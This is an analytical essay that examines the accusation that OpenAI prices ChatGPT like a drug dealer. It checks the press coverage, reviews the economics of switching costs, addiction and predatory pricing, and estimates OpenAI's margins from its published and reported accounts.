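# The "crack cocaine" accusation against OpenAI's pricing

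## What Futurism reported and who the critics were

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, sells artificial intelligence at prices that many observers think are too low to last. Some of them suspect that it plans to give the product away or sell it cheaply until people depend on it, then raise the price. In June 2026 this suspected plan was called the "crack" approach to AI, after the smokable and highly addictive form of cocaine. The name compares OpenAI to a dealer who supposedly gives new customers their first doses free.

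The phrase reached the press on 16 June 2026, when the technology news site Futurism published *OpenAI Is Taking the “Crack Cocaine” Approach to Pricing*, a short article that senior editor Victor Tangermann built around it. He quotes two critics, both unnamed Reddit users. The phrase came from one of them, who described the approach as "Give it to people for free, get them hooked, then jack up prices." The other wrote that AI providers are "massively subsidizing token usage on these flat rate plans" and called this "simply unsustainable".

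Those are different complaints, because a company that cannot keep paying for its customers' usage may be reckless, short of money or betting on cheaper computers next year, without acting like a drug dealer. The second Reddit user was also talking about the whole industry. So the drug comparison rests on one anonymous comment and on Tangermann, who calls it "an insightful metaphor" and writes that OpenAI's behaviour "sounds an awful lot like a drug dealer". The anonymous comment may be right, but Tangermann quotes no economist, former employee or customer in support of it, so the case depends on the facts he presents alongside it.

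### How OpenAI charges

AI companies measure the use of a model in tokens, small units of text that are often only part of a word. Developers and firms that want a model inside their own software reach it through an API (application programming interface) and pay per token. Under this metered billing, customers pay for the amount they use, as with electricity, instead of a flat monthly fee.

Most individuals never see a token price because they use the free version of ChatGPT or pay a flat monthly fee, $20 for the Plus plan or $200 for Pro. TechRadar's *People are starting to think ChatGPT is too cheap*, published the same day as Tangermann's article, reported that these prices had not changed since launch. Each plan has a usage limit, which caps how much a subscriber can use in a set period. A heavy user who stays under the cap pays the same as a light user but may cost OpenAI many times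 more to serve.

Tangermann's news was that OpenAI and many competitors were "debating whether to boost prices dramatically" by moving from subscriptions to token-based billing. He treats the change of method and the rise in price as one event, and they need not be. Somebody who asks ChatGPT for a recipe twice a week might pay less on a meter. A programmer who keeps AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) running all day might pay vastly more. And a company that is still debating has not yet done it: on Tangermann's own account, OpenAI in June 2026 still sold both subscriptions and metered access. (A week later DSHR's Blog (2026) claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all already moved customers to token-based pricing, which goes well beyond what Tangermann reported.)

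### Losses and the $14,000 subscription

Tangermann opens with OpenAI's net loss for 2025. It was just under $39 billion, according to the audited accounts that the newsletter writer Ed Zitron described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*. Tangermann adds that a source told the Financial Times much of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge.

He then writes that a $200 Pro subscription costs OpenAI as much as $14,000 a month if the subscriber uses all of it, which misreads the source. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* makes clear that the research firm SemiAnalysis bought the plans, ran long coding tasks until it hit the limits, and valued the tokens at API prices. So $14,000 is what a customer would have paid for the same tokens through the API, not what OpenAI spent to produce them. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who had noticed the same confusion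 elsewhere and objected that the API price "already includes profit margin". This is a decent reply to part of the accusation, which also came from Reddit that day.

### Altman's meter

As evidence, Tangermann reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued "earlier this month" (which would be June) that intelligence will be a utility that people buy from OpenAI on a meter.

Altman made the remark three months earlier, at BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington. Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, includes it, and BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* page dates the event to 11 March 2026. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quoted the remark that same week and identified the interviewer as Adebayo Ogunlesi, a member of OpenAI's board. The reason for the dating error is unclear. Altman did talk about money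 in early June, when customers were complaining about their bills, and people continued to discuss the March remark long after the summit. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* credited it with having "reignited discussions" about the economics of AI.

Altman made the meter remark in March, to an audience of infrastructure investors and officials, while discussing the shortage of computing power. In June, when companies were alarmed at their AI spending, it would have sounded like a warning of higher bills. According to Rev's transcript, he first said that OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", borrowing a slogan that he admitted had not quite worked out for the energy industry. A couple of minutes later he said that every model provider's business would come to look like "selling tokens", at prices depending on the size of the model and how much reasoning it does. He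 made the meter remark next, then warned that if supply falls short of demand, either OpenAI cannot sell the service or "the price gets really high and it kind of goes to rich people". His remedy was "to just flood the market".

*Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune report published the next day, also presented the utility idea as part of a plan for abundance. Read in full, the passage is therefore an argument for building more data centres so that prices stay low. It describes a way of charging and does not announce a price increase.

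These remarks do not clear OpenAI. Altman had an obvious interest in telling that audience to build, and his intentions for 2026 do not bind anyone in 2030. "Flood the market" is also almost what Tangermann accuses the dealer of doing. Altman told the same audience that he wanted people "to just use it for everything", and a firm that charges by usage earns more when people use more. A critic who already believes in the plan will find its first half in this transcript. The second half, raising the price for people who can no longer leave, appears only as something Altman said he wanted to prevent.

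### The half-billion-dollar bill

Tangermann's last example is a company whose chief financial officer "accidentally racked up half a billion dollars" in one month. The money was spent on Claude, which is made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Tangermann says so, but this is easy to miss in an article about OpenAI's pricing.

The story began with one sentence in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), published on 28 May. An unnamed AI consultant said that an unnamed client had spent that much in one month because it had not capped employees' use of their Claude licences. Every later version goes back to this consultant. The original did not mention a CFO. Futurism's first write-up added one as a joke, imagining what he must be thinking. On 2 June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) attributed the spending to "a CFO client", and Axios' *Sam Altman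 dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), published the same day, described a CFO who "accidentally oversaw" the bill. By mid-June, Tangermann wrote that the CFO had run up the bill himself.

The sum is possible, but it is a large claim to base on a single anonymous source. Axios put Anthropic on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue, or a little over $4 billion a month. If the sum is right, one careless client supplied about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue that month.

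Axios explained the bill by saying that nobody had capped what employees could use. ProPakistani (2026) added that Claude's enterprise plan charges for usage on top of a fee for each seat, so buying the licences does not cap the spending. Even if the story is true in every detail, nothing in the original report suggests that the price of a token had gone up, yet Tangermann offers the bill as an example of "spiking API prices". The episode does show how quickly metered charges can grow when nobody monitors them, which is a fair concern if OpenAI moves its subscribers to metered billing.

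Near the end, Tangermann concedes that a price war among AI companies could force them to lower prices instead of raising them. This fits poorly with his headline, because the dealer in the metaphor doesn't face that pressure from competitors.

### Earlier versions of the charge

Others had made the accusation earlier, and some of their versions are better than the one that made the headline. By September 2025, an essay on the website of VUB, a university in Brussels, had compared AI companies with technology firms that used investors' billions to run at a loss and crush their competitors, then made a profit at users' expense. The essay cited OpenAI and Google, which were giving their chatbots to American universities for free in the hope of winning over students.

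That November, the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* quoted a named critic, Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research. He said the plan behind a wave of free offers in India was to get people "hooked" on generative AI "before asking them to pay for it". Pathak was describing a commercial strategy, for which India offered scale and a young audience.

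The most developed argument appeared in the Australian science magazine Particle. In *Reliant and Compliant*, online by late November 2025, Keelan Powell called free AI "a trap". He argued that people build a free product into the way they work, so moving to a rival later carries a switching cost in money, time or convenience. When the company starts charging, or charges more, many will pay because paying is less trouble than leaving. Powell cited precedents from scientific software. The makers of ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, cancelled users' perpetual licences in early 2025 and moved to subscriptions. He writes that many scientists facing changes of this kind accepted the new cost because rebuilding their workflow was too much effort. Switching costs can keep a chemist using ChemDraw without any addiction to it.

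Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), published on 12 March, the day after Altman's talk, said AI companies were "hooking users with low prices that won't last", as Amazon and Uber had done. But May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that the AI companies would go public and raise prices "because they have to". A price rise that shareholders force on a loss-making company hurts customers just as much as one planned from the start, but it is much weaker evidence of a scheme. A week after Futurism's article, DSHR's Blog accused the AI platforms of running "the drug-dealer's algorithm".

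### OpenAI's side

Tangermann quotes no comment from OpenAI. The company does not seem to have answered him or the Reddit users directly, though its executives had been talking about cost for months.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026) reported that, according to the company, the ads would help keep the service at "free and affordable price points". Days later OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defended the decision at Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quoted her as saying that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". By early June, according to Axios, Altman was telling business customers that cost had become "all of a sudden a huge issue" and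 that he wanted them never to have to worry about AI being affordable. In the same week he called corporate worry about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

The advertising plan matters most here, because OpenAI set out to do it and it offers a way to pay for free users without charging them. The rest consists of statements that a company planning to raise prices later would also have every reason to make. Altman's January 2025 post about the $200 plan, which TechRadar reprinted, is harder to explain as public relations. He wrote that OpenAI was losing money on Pro subscriptions because people "use it much more than we expected". If that is true, the company did not intend at least one of its subsidies.

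Without the drug, the accusation comes down to four premises:

1. OpenAI sells its AI below cost, charging users less than it spends on serving them.
2. Users become dependent on it, through habit, need or switching costs, so that they would find it hard to stop or to move to a rival.
3. Once they depend on it, OpenAI raises the price, either openly or by giving them less for the same money.
4. OpenAI does this on purpose, and in doing it wrongs its users as a dealer wrongs an addict.

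## Why a company might charge little now and more later

Economists have studied the pattern in the first three premises since the 1980s, mostly in markets such as bank accounts, razor blades and photocopier repairs. In introductory pricing, a firm charges little at first to win customers and expects to charge more later. This can work without addiction, and it does not always leave customers worse off.

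### Switching costs

The usual explanation starts with switching costs. In their research survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Farrell and Klemperer trace these costs to investments in one seller that a customer would have to repeat with another, such as buying equipment or learning how the product works. Some switching costs are psychological, and others exist only because a firm created them, as airlines did with frequent-flyer programmes.

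They can be surprisingly large. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate by the economist Matthew Shum that households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost them $3.43 on average, which was more than any of the brands cost to buy. (A figure like that also suggests that these costs are hard to measure.)

*Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes how these costs give a firm a choice between setting a low price to gain market share and setting a high price to profit from its existing customers. With introductory pricing, the firm charges the low price first and the high price later.

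### A model with two periods

The simplest version of the theory has two identical firms and one customer, who buys one unit in each of two periods. A firm spends c1 to supply the unit in the first period and c2 in the second. Switching firms between periods costs the customer s. Neither firm can promise its second-period price in advance.

Suppose the customer bought from firm A in the first period. In the second, firm B is willing to sell at its own cost, c2, but switching to B would take a further s in money and trouble. A can therefore charge just under c2 + s without losing the sale, and makes a profit of s.

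Now go back to the first period, when the customer has no tie to either firm. Both firms can see that whoever wins this customer will make s later, so each is willing to lose up to s now. They bid against each other until the price reaches c1 − s. The results are:

- first price = c1 − s
- second price = c2 + s
- total payment = c1 + c2

The customer gains s at the start and loses s later, so the two cancel. The price goes up only if c2 + s is greater than c1 − s, which means that twice the switching cost (2s) must exceed the fall in the cost of supply (c1 − c2).

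| Case | c1 | c2 | s | First price | Second price | Total paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay level, leaving is hard | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Costs fall, leaving is hard | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Costs fall, leaving is easy | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 12 |

When costs stay level, the price quadruples, which is the kind of increase the Reddit user had in mind. When costs fall by 80% and leaving is hard, the price still doubles. But when costs fall and leaving is easy, the price drops by two thirds. This happens even though the firm sells at a loss in the first period and recovers that loss in the second from a customer who would find it inconvenient to leave.

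The gap between a company's later price and its cost at that time is better evidence of whether it is profiting from lock-in than whether the price rose or fell. A company can profit from lock-in while its price falls, or raise its price without overcharging customers. Outsiders can look up the price but seldom know the cost, so they can seldom measure the gap.

### When customers lose

Farrell and Klemperer write of the low first-period prices that there is "nothing predatory about them", and compare them with the gifts that banks offer for opening an account. In this model the customer pays exactly what the two units cost to supply. That result needs quite a lot of assumptions, though, and the customer's foresight is not one of them. So long as the firms are identical and look ahead, they bid away the later profit even if the customer thinks only about today's price. (If one firm has lower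 costs than the other, the customer's expectations start to matter.)

The result does require enough competition that firms give the whole of s back to the customer at the start. This is less likely when a few firms charge old and new customers the same price, as OpenAI does with a $20 subscription. A firm with many existing customers then has a reason to keep its price up and let smaller rivals take the new customers, who therefore get less of a bargain too. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. The limited evidence they found on profits mostly suggested that switching costs raise those too, although one study of orange juice and margarine found the opposite.

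The first price may also be unable to fall far enough. Suppose the first unit costs 4 to supply and s is 6. The model gives a first price of −2, so the firm would have to pay people to become customers, and many would take the money and never come back. The firm may instead stop at zero or spend the difference on advertising. Either way, the customer is charged the full c2 + s later without having received the full s at the start. This possibility is a problem for any company that gives its basic product away, because an ordinary price can't go below zero.

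In the model, the same customer gets the low price and later pays the high one. In practice, a student may use a chatbot free for three years and then, out of habit, keep using it at a job where the employer pays. The average price may be fair, but the employer pays the high price without having received the low one.

Assuming that the customer buys exactly one unit each time leaves out another loss. Real customers can vary how much they use, so they use too much of a service while it sells below cost and too little once it sells above cost. Farrell and Klemperer also point out that a firm can exploit locked-in customers just as well by lowering quality as by raising the price. For a chatbot subscription, this could mean a tighter usage limit or a weaker model for the same monthly fee.

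Finally, the model leaves out interest and the chance that a customer will stop buying. Farrell and Klemperer describe a version that includes both and runs for more periods. φ is the probability that a customer is still in the market next period, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next period. New firms, which can enter freely, charge c − φδs, and established firms charge their existing customers c + (1 − φδ)s. With c = 10, s = 6 and φδ = 0.5, new customers pay 7 and existing customers pay 13. If φδ were close to 1, they would pay about 4 and 10. Firms therefore offer a smaller discount to win a customer when they can count on less future business from that customer.

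### When the bargain ends

Nothing so far explains why a company would raise its prices in one year and not another. Farrell and Klemperer write the value of a firm as

V(t) = π(t) + δV(t+1),

where π(t) is this period's profit and V(t+1) is what the firm will be worth next period, which depends on how many customers it wins now. A price cut reduces π(t) and, by attracting customers, increases V(t+1). In a fast-growing market the future customers are worth more, so firms will usually charge less today.

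The same equation gives a firm that is short of cash a reason to charge more now, because future profits are worth little to a company that has to pay its bills this month. Farrell and Klemperer cite work by Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein, who found that during recessions the most financially constrained American supermarket chains raised their prices relative to other chains. The chains presumably had not planned these increases when they first attracted their shoppers. The forced price rises that May Habib predicted for AI companies would be of the same kind.

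### Addictive goods

The economics of addiction helps explain why a company might charge little now and more later, but less than the drug comparison suggests. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. They apply this definition to cocaine and cigarettes, but also to work, music, television, jogging and religion.

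By this definition, it would not be surprising if ChatGPT were addictive for some people, but that would not be much of an accusation, because an addiction can be beneficial. Becker and Murphy treat past use as a stock that builds up through "learning by doing". They call an addiction harmful if past use lowers a person's later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. A programmer who gets better at using a model, earns more as a result and therefore uses it more has a beneficial addiction in their sense.

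In the theory of rational addiction, addicts consider the full price of a good, which is its market price plus the money value of the later effects of using it now. Past use of a harmful good makes further use more attractive but also raises its full price, and addiction occurs only if the attraction grows by more than the full price does.

*An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) tested the theory on smoking and found that demand responded to price almost twice as strongly in the long run as in the short run. At that ratio, a price cut that raised sales by 4% at first would eventually raise them by nearly 8%, because smoking more this year leads people to smoke more in later years. A seller with market power therefore has a reason to charge less now, giving up some of this year's profit to earn more later.

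This argument only works if the company has market power. A smoker addicted to nicotine can buy another company's cigarettes, so a small firm that cut its price to create new smokers would partly be creating customers for its competitors. Similarly, someone who can no longer write a report without a chatbot, but doesn't care which one, is as much a future customer for Google and Anthropic as for OpenAI. For OpenAI to profit from the dependence it creates, people have to depend on ChatGPT in particular, or rivals have to be scarce.

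The market for illegal drugs seems to work this way too. In a footnote, Farrell and Klemperer mention an argument by Peter Skott and Gunnar Jepsen that tough drug policy may encourage dealers to market aggressively to new users, because it makes changing dealers harder and so makes each new user more valuable to the dealer who finds him first.

Economists still argue about how far addicts look ahead. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi showed that the earlier statistical support for Becker and Murphy's theory was "very fragile". They then ran a better test, using cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet imposed, and found that smoking fell after a future increase was announced. So smokers seem to think about future prices, at least a little. This matters because people can limit how much they come to rely on a product if they expect its price to rise, and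 may later wish they had if they didn't see the rise coming.

### Other reasons for a low price

A company may set a price that looks too low without planning to raise it later. The simplest example is a free sample, which lets people find out whether they like a product. A sample can be profitable even if people are free to leave and the price never changes, because some of them will like the product enough to buy it. The free version of ChatGPT partly serves this purpose, but unlike a sample, it doesn't run out.

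A loss leader is a product that a shop sells cheaply to bring people in, expecting them to buy other things at a profit. Farrell and Klemperer consider this closely related to introductory pricing, because shoppers who come for cheap milk will pay more for unadvertised biscuits rather than go to another shop for them. But the milk can stay cheap indefinitely, whereas an introductory price later rises. A ChatGPT plan that lost money but persuaded companies to buy API access would be a loss leader.

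With a flat monthly fee, light users often pay for heavy ones. Suppose ten people pay $20 each. Nine of them cost the company $10 each to serve, and the tenth costs $80. The company takes in $200 and spends $170, so it makes money even though the tenth subscriber costs four times what he pays. It doesn't need to raise prices as long as the light users stay. SemiAnalysis tested a $200 plan by running it to its limits, which shows how much an extremely heavy user can consume but provides very little information about light users.

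A company may also set its price with future costs in mind. If a unit costs 10 this year and will cost 2 next year, a company that charges 6 in both years breaks even without ever raising its price. This sounds innocent, and it may be. However, a rival could offer the same thing for 2 next year, so the company can keep charging 6 only if leaving would cost its customers at least 4. This is in fact the two-period model again, with s = 4. A subscription that has cost $20 since launch could be making money from lock-in today if the cost of serving it has fallen enough. (The low price may also help to bring costs down, if serving more people makes each of them cheaper to serve.)

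A company can have several of these motives at once, and may not know how much each contributes to its low price. But only introductory pricing relies on charging the same customers more for the same product later.

### Predatory pricing

A company that uses predatory pricing also charges little now and more later, but the low price is aimed at its competitors. It sells below cost until they leave the market or stop competing on price, then recovers its losses by charging more than it could have charged before.

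The American legal test comes from the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), a case about cigarettes. Liggett, a small manufacturer, had introduced cheap generic cigarettes in 1980. Brown & Williamson brought out its own in 1984 and gave wholesalers larger rebates. Liggett sued, claiming that its rival was selling at a loss to force up the price of generics and protect its profits on branded cigarettes. To win such a case, a plaintiff has to prove two things:

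1. The rival's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs.
2. The rival had a reasonable prospect of recovering its losses through later prices above the competitive level. (For a claim of monopolisation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, the standard is a "dangerous probability".)

The Court did not settle which measure of cost is appropriate, because both companies had agreed to use average variable cost. It accepted that a reasonable jury could find that Brown & Williamson had intended to harm competition and had sold below cost for 18 months. Liggett still lost, because it could not show that Brown & Williamson was likely to gain the power to raise generic prices above the competitive level. Brown & Williamson had only 11 or 12% of the market, so to recover each $1 it had lost, it would have needed the industry to make about $9 in extra profit, of which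 other manufacturers would have collected $8. The Court reasoned that when a predator fails to recover its losses, its low prices are generally "a boon to consumers".

A firm in the two-period model would pass the first part of this test and fail the second. It sells below cost and makes the money back, but its rival never leaves the market or raises its price, and still offers to sell at c2 in the second period.

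Very few plaintiffs prove both parts. Hemphill and Weiser, in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing*, report that such claims have fallen into disuse since the decision. Wansley and Weinstein (2023), in *Venture Predation*, think courts have underestimated start-ups that use venture capital to sell below cost. They argue that these firms think predatory pricing is worth trying and could work, while the legal standard is "nearly impossible for plaintiffs to satisfy". This argument could obviously be applied to OpenAI, which is funded by investors and losing money, but that does not show that OpenAI is trying to drive competitors out of the market.

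British regulators have sometimes acted against the pricing pattern itself. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 2001 case in which the drug company NAPP charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the community market, where it made follow-on sales. The Office of Fair Trading limited the community price to five times the hospital price.

No regulator, plaintiff or scholar appears to have applied the *Brooke Group* test to OpenAI or another AI company, although an obscure or foreign example may exist. The FTC, the American competition regulator, held a workshop on predatory pricing, *Competition Snuffed Out* (2024), but that falls far short of a legal case. One antitrust complaint about ChatGPT's price makes roughly the opposite accusation. According to *Microsoft accused of trying to manipulate AI pricing via its OpenAI investment*, the plaintiffs allege that Microsoft used an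 exclusive deal to restrict OpenAI's supply of computing power and keep ChatGPT's price high.

OpenAI would find it hard to recover its losses while it has large competitors. In *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta compare OpenAI to Netscape, the newcomer in the 1990s browser market, and Google to Microsoft, the incumbent that responded to it. They note that every use of an AI model costs its provider money, which was hardly true of browsers, and that this favours companies able to pay for AI out of their other businesses. Google has far more of those than OpenAI does. On 11 June 2026, five days before Tangermann's article, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* reported that OpenAI was considering cheaper tokens because it expected Anthropic to cut its prices. OpenAI had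 not yet decided, but a company considering price cuts because it expects a rival to make them does not yet have the power over prices that Liggett failed to prove.

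## Whether OpenAI sells below cost

"Below cost" can mean three different things here. A heavy subscriber may use more computing power than the monthly fee pays for. Subscriptions as a whole may bring in less than they cost to serve. Or the company may spend more than it earns, including on things that have nothing to do with answering anyone's questions. For OpenAI the answers seem to be yes, probably not, and yes by a very wide margin. (Free users are a simpler case, because they pay nothing.)

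### Subscribers who use everything

The best evidence on heavy subscribers is a SemiAnalysis test, announced on 10 June 2026, which is the source of Tangermann's $14,000 figure. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, people had long assumed that a $200 plan ran out at about $2,000 worth of tokens a month. SemiAnalysis got about $8,000 worth from Anthropic's $200 plan and about $14,000 worth, or 70 times the fee, from OpenAI's. Both figures are at list price, meaning the published API prices per million input and output tokens.

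Even DSHR's Blog, which is firmly on the accusers' side, concedes that these figures don't reveal what it costs to generate a token.

To get from the price to the cost, we need the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before research, training and overheads. SemiAnalysis assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic earn a gross margin of 75% on API sales, so that every dollar of tokens costs 25 cents to produce. If F is the monthly fee, V is the list price of everything a plan allows and g is the gross margin, then

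cost of full use = V × (1 − g)

break-even utilisation = F ÷ [V × (1 − g)]

Utilisation is the share of a plan's usage limit that a subscriber consumes. The $200 ChatGPT Pro plan allows $14,000 of tokens, which cost OpenAI a quarter of that, or $3,500, so OpenAI breaks even at 5.7% utilisation and profits below it. At full utilisation, it loses $3,300 per subscriber, a gross margin of −1,650%. The $20 plan allows about $700 of tokens, which cost $175, so it breaks even at 11.4%. Tom's Hardware gives the same break-even points, along with 10% for Anthropic's $200 plan and 20% for its cheaper ones.

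These results depend heavily on the 75%:

| Assumed API gross margin | Cost of full use, $200 plan | Break-even | Margin at full use | Cost of full use, $20 plan | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,400 | 14.3% | −600% | $70 | 28.6% |
| 75% | $3,500 | 5.7% | −1,650% | $175 | 11.4% |
| 50% | $7,000 | 2.9% | −3,400% | $350 | 5.7% |

Some evidence supports the 75% row for Anthropic. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from May, estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% since the start of the year. I know of no equally direct estimate for OpenAI's API, so the 50% row may be closer for OpenAI. Ed Zitron calls SemiAnalysis "extremely pro-AI", and if he is right, the firm is more likely to have overestimated the margin than underestimated it.

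The choice hardly matters for a subscriber who uses the whole allowance. OpenAI would need a gross margin of 98.6% on its API to break even on that person, and nobody suggests its margin is that high. The accusers are therefore right that OpenAI sells below cost to its heaviest users.

Tangermann's figure would be right if OpenAI had no spare computing power and API customers were waiting to buy at list price. Each token a subscriber used would then displace a sale, and a Pro subscriber who hit every limit would cost OpenAI $14,000 in lost revenue. Altman did talk about a shortage in March, and Nishball and colleagues expected demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future. But OpenAI was considering price cuts in June, which would make little sense if customers were waiting to buy at the old price.

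### Subscriptions as a whole

Whether a plan makes money depends on how much of their limit subscribers use on average, so a fairly small change in who subscribes can turn a profit into a loss. Suppose most people on the $20 plan use 5% of their limit and a few use all of it. If one subscriber in twenty uses the full limit, average utilisation is just under 10%. At SemiAnalysis's margin, the average subscriber then costs OpenAI $17, leaving it $3. If one in ten uses the full limit, the average subscriber costs $25 and OpenAI loses $5.

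Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published average utilisation for any OpenAI plan. The nearest substitute comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month. On OpenAI's $20 plan, $75 of tokens would be 10.7% of the limit, just under SemiAnalysis's break-even point. On the $200 plan, it would be about 0.5%.

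This is only a rough guide. These are office workers at companies that pay for what their staff use, and so have a reason to monitor it. People who use ChatGPT at home for recipes and homework probably consume much less.

Programmers can use far more tokens. Nishball and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month. They put the effective price of such work on one Anthropic model at $0.99 per million tokens, which is low because most of the tokens are repeated input that Anthropic bills at a discount. At that price, the average employee would use nearly $5,000 of tokens a month, and a company selling a plan only to such users would lose a lot of money.

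But subscribers to the $200 plan are a small part of OpenAI's market. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that OpenAI had over 100 million paying users and that consumers supplied about half of its revenue. Half of the third quarter's $10 billion, divided among 100 million users, is about $17 each per month. This estimate is rough, because some of those users may have business accounts and some consumer revenue comes from advertisements. Still, if the average is around $17, only a small minority can be on the $200 plan.

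Fortune (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had improved its "compute margin" that year. This internal figure is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, so it excludes the cost of serving free users. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that free users cost OpenAI $2.9 billion and that its overall gross margin of 33% already included this cost.

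A 33% margin on 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion means direct costs of about $8.8 billion. Excluding the cost of serving free users lowers that figure to $5.9 billion, a margin of about 55% on paying customers.

The consumer plans probably did not lose money overall in 2025. If businesses had supplied half of the revenue and the consumer plans had only broken even, businesses would have needed a margin of 110% to produce the 55% average, which is impossible. The business share was probably smaller than half, which would raise the required margin further. OpenAI's audited accounts imply a lower average margin of 43%. At that average, businesses would have needed a margin of at least 85%, which is possible but unlikely.

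ChatGPT's consumer plans, taken together, probably covered the direct cost of serving their subscribers in 2025. I am less sure about 2026, because Nishball and colleagues say AI agents "began to really work" in December 2025, and agents use far more tokens than conversations do. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that gross margin rose from 33% to 39% early in 2026, which is somewhat reassuring.

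In January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on Pro subscriptions. His statement is the only direct evidence from the company that a whole plan ran at a loss, but OpenAI has since changed the plan's models and limits. Its direct costs also fell from about 72% of revenue in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Pro may still lose money because it attracts heavy users, but Altman's statement is too old to establish whether it does.

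### What free users cost

PitchBook's $2.9 billion covers 910 million people. If that is the annual cost, each free user costs OpenAI about $3.20 a year, or 27 cents a month. The drug comparison suggests a dealer who gives up a significant amount of money to win each new customer. OpenAI spends very little on each user, and the total is large only because it has so many.

Advertising now covers part of the cost of the free version. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, put OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion as of August 2026. That is about a third of PitchBook's estimate of the free version's cost, even before subtracting the cost of selling the ads, so the free version still runs at a loss.

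### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI is a private company and has put off any stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It does not appear to have published a prospectus. The most detailed figures come from the audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified:

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
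|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

The net loss grew almost eightfold and made headlines, but it is the least useful figure for judging prices. It includes a $41.55 billion loss that OpenAI recorded when it converted from a nonprofit to a for-profit company in 2025, because certain investors' rights had changed in value. Higher subscription prices would not have prevented that loss.

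OpenAI's operating loss, which excludes this charge, more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but revenue grew faster, so the operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60.

Cost of revenue is the line closest to the cost of serving customers, and according to TechSpot, its increase probably reflects the cost of running the models. Subtracting it from revenue gives a gross margin of 28% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The second figure is higher than the 33% that PitchBook and Sacra give, though all three margins are positive. The gap might exist because companies have some freedom in where they record the cost of free users, but that is a guess.

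OpenAI's cost of revenue is relevant to the *Brooke Group* test because it is the nearest published equivalent to the average variable cost used in that case. By that measure, OpenAI as a whole sold above cost in both years, although a plaintiff could still base a claim on a single product, such as the Pro plan.

The accounts also rule out one of the accusers' larger claims. DSHR's Blog wrote that estimates of the subsidy typically had AI companies spending $8 to $14 for each $1 of revenue. OpenAI's total expenses in 2025, including research, marketing and lawyers, were $2.60 for each $1 of revenue. A ratio of 8 or 14 might be right for some very heavy users, but it is too high for the company as a whole.

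For 2026 there are only figures that reached the press from investors' documents:

| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Loss per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7bn | about $7.0bn | $1.22 |
| Second quarter | $6.7bn | $10.1bn | $1.50 |
| Third quarter | $10.0bn | $10.9bn | $1.09 |

The first row is based on The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*, and the others on Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), in The Next Web. The "adjusted" loss leaves out some expenses, chiefly the shares that OpenAI gives its employees. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts these at $2.6 billion in the third quarter, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

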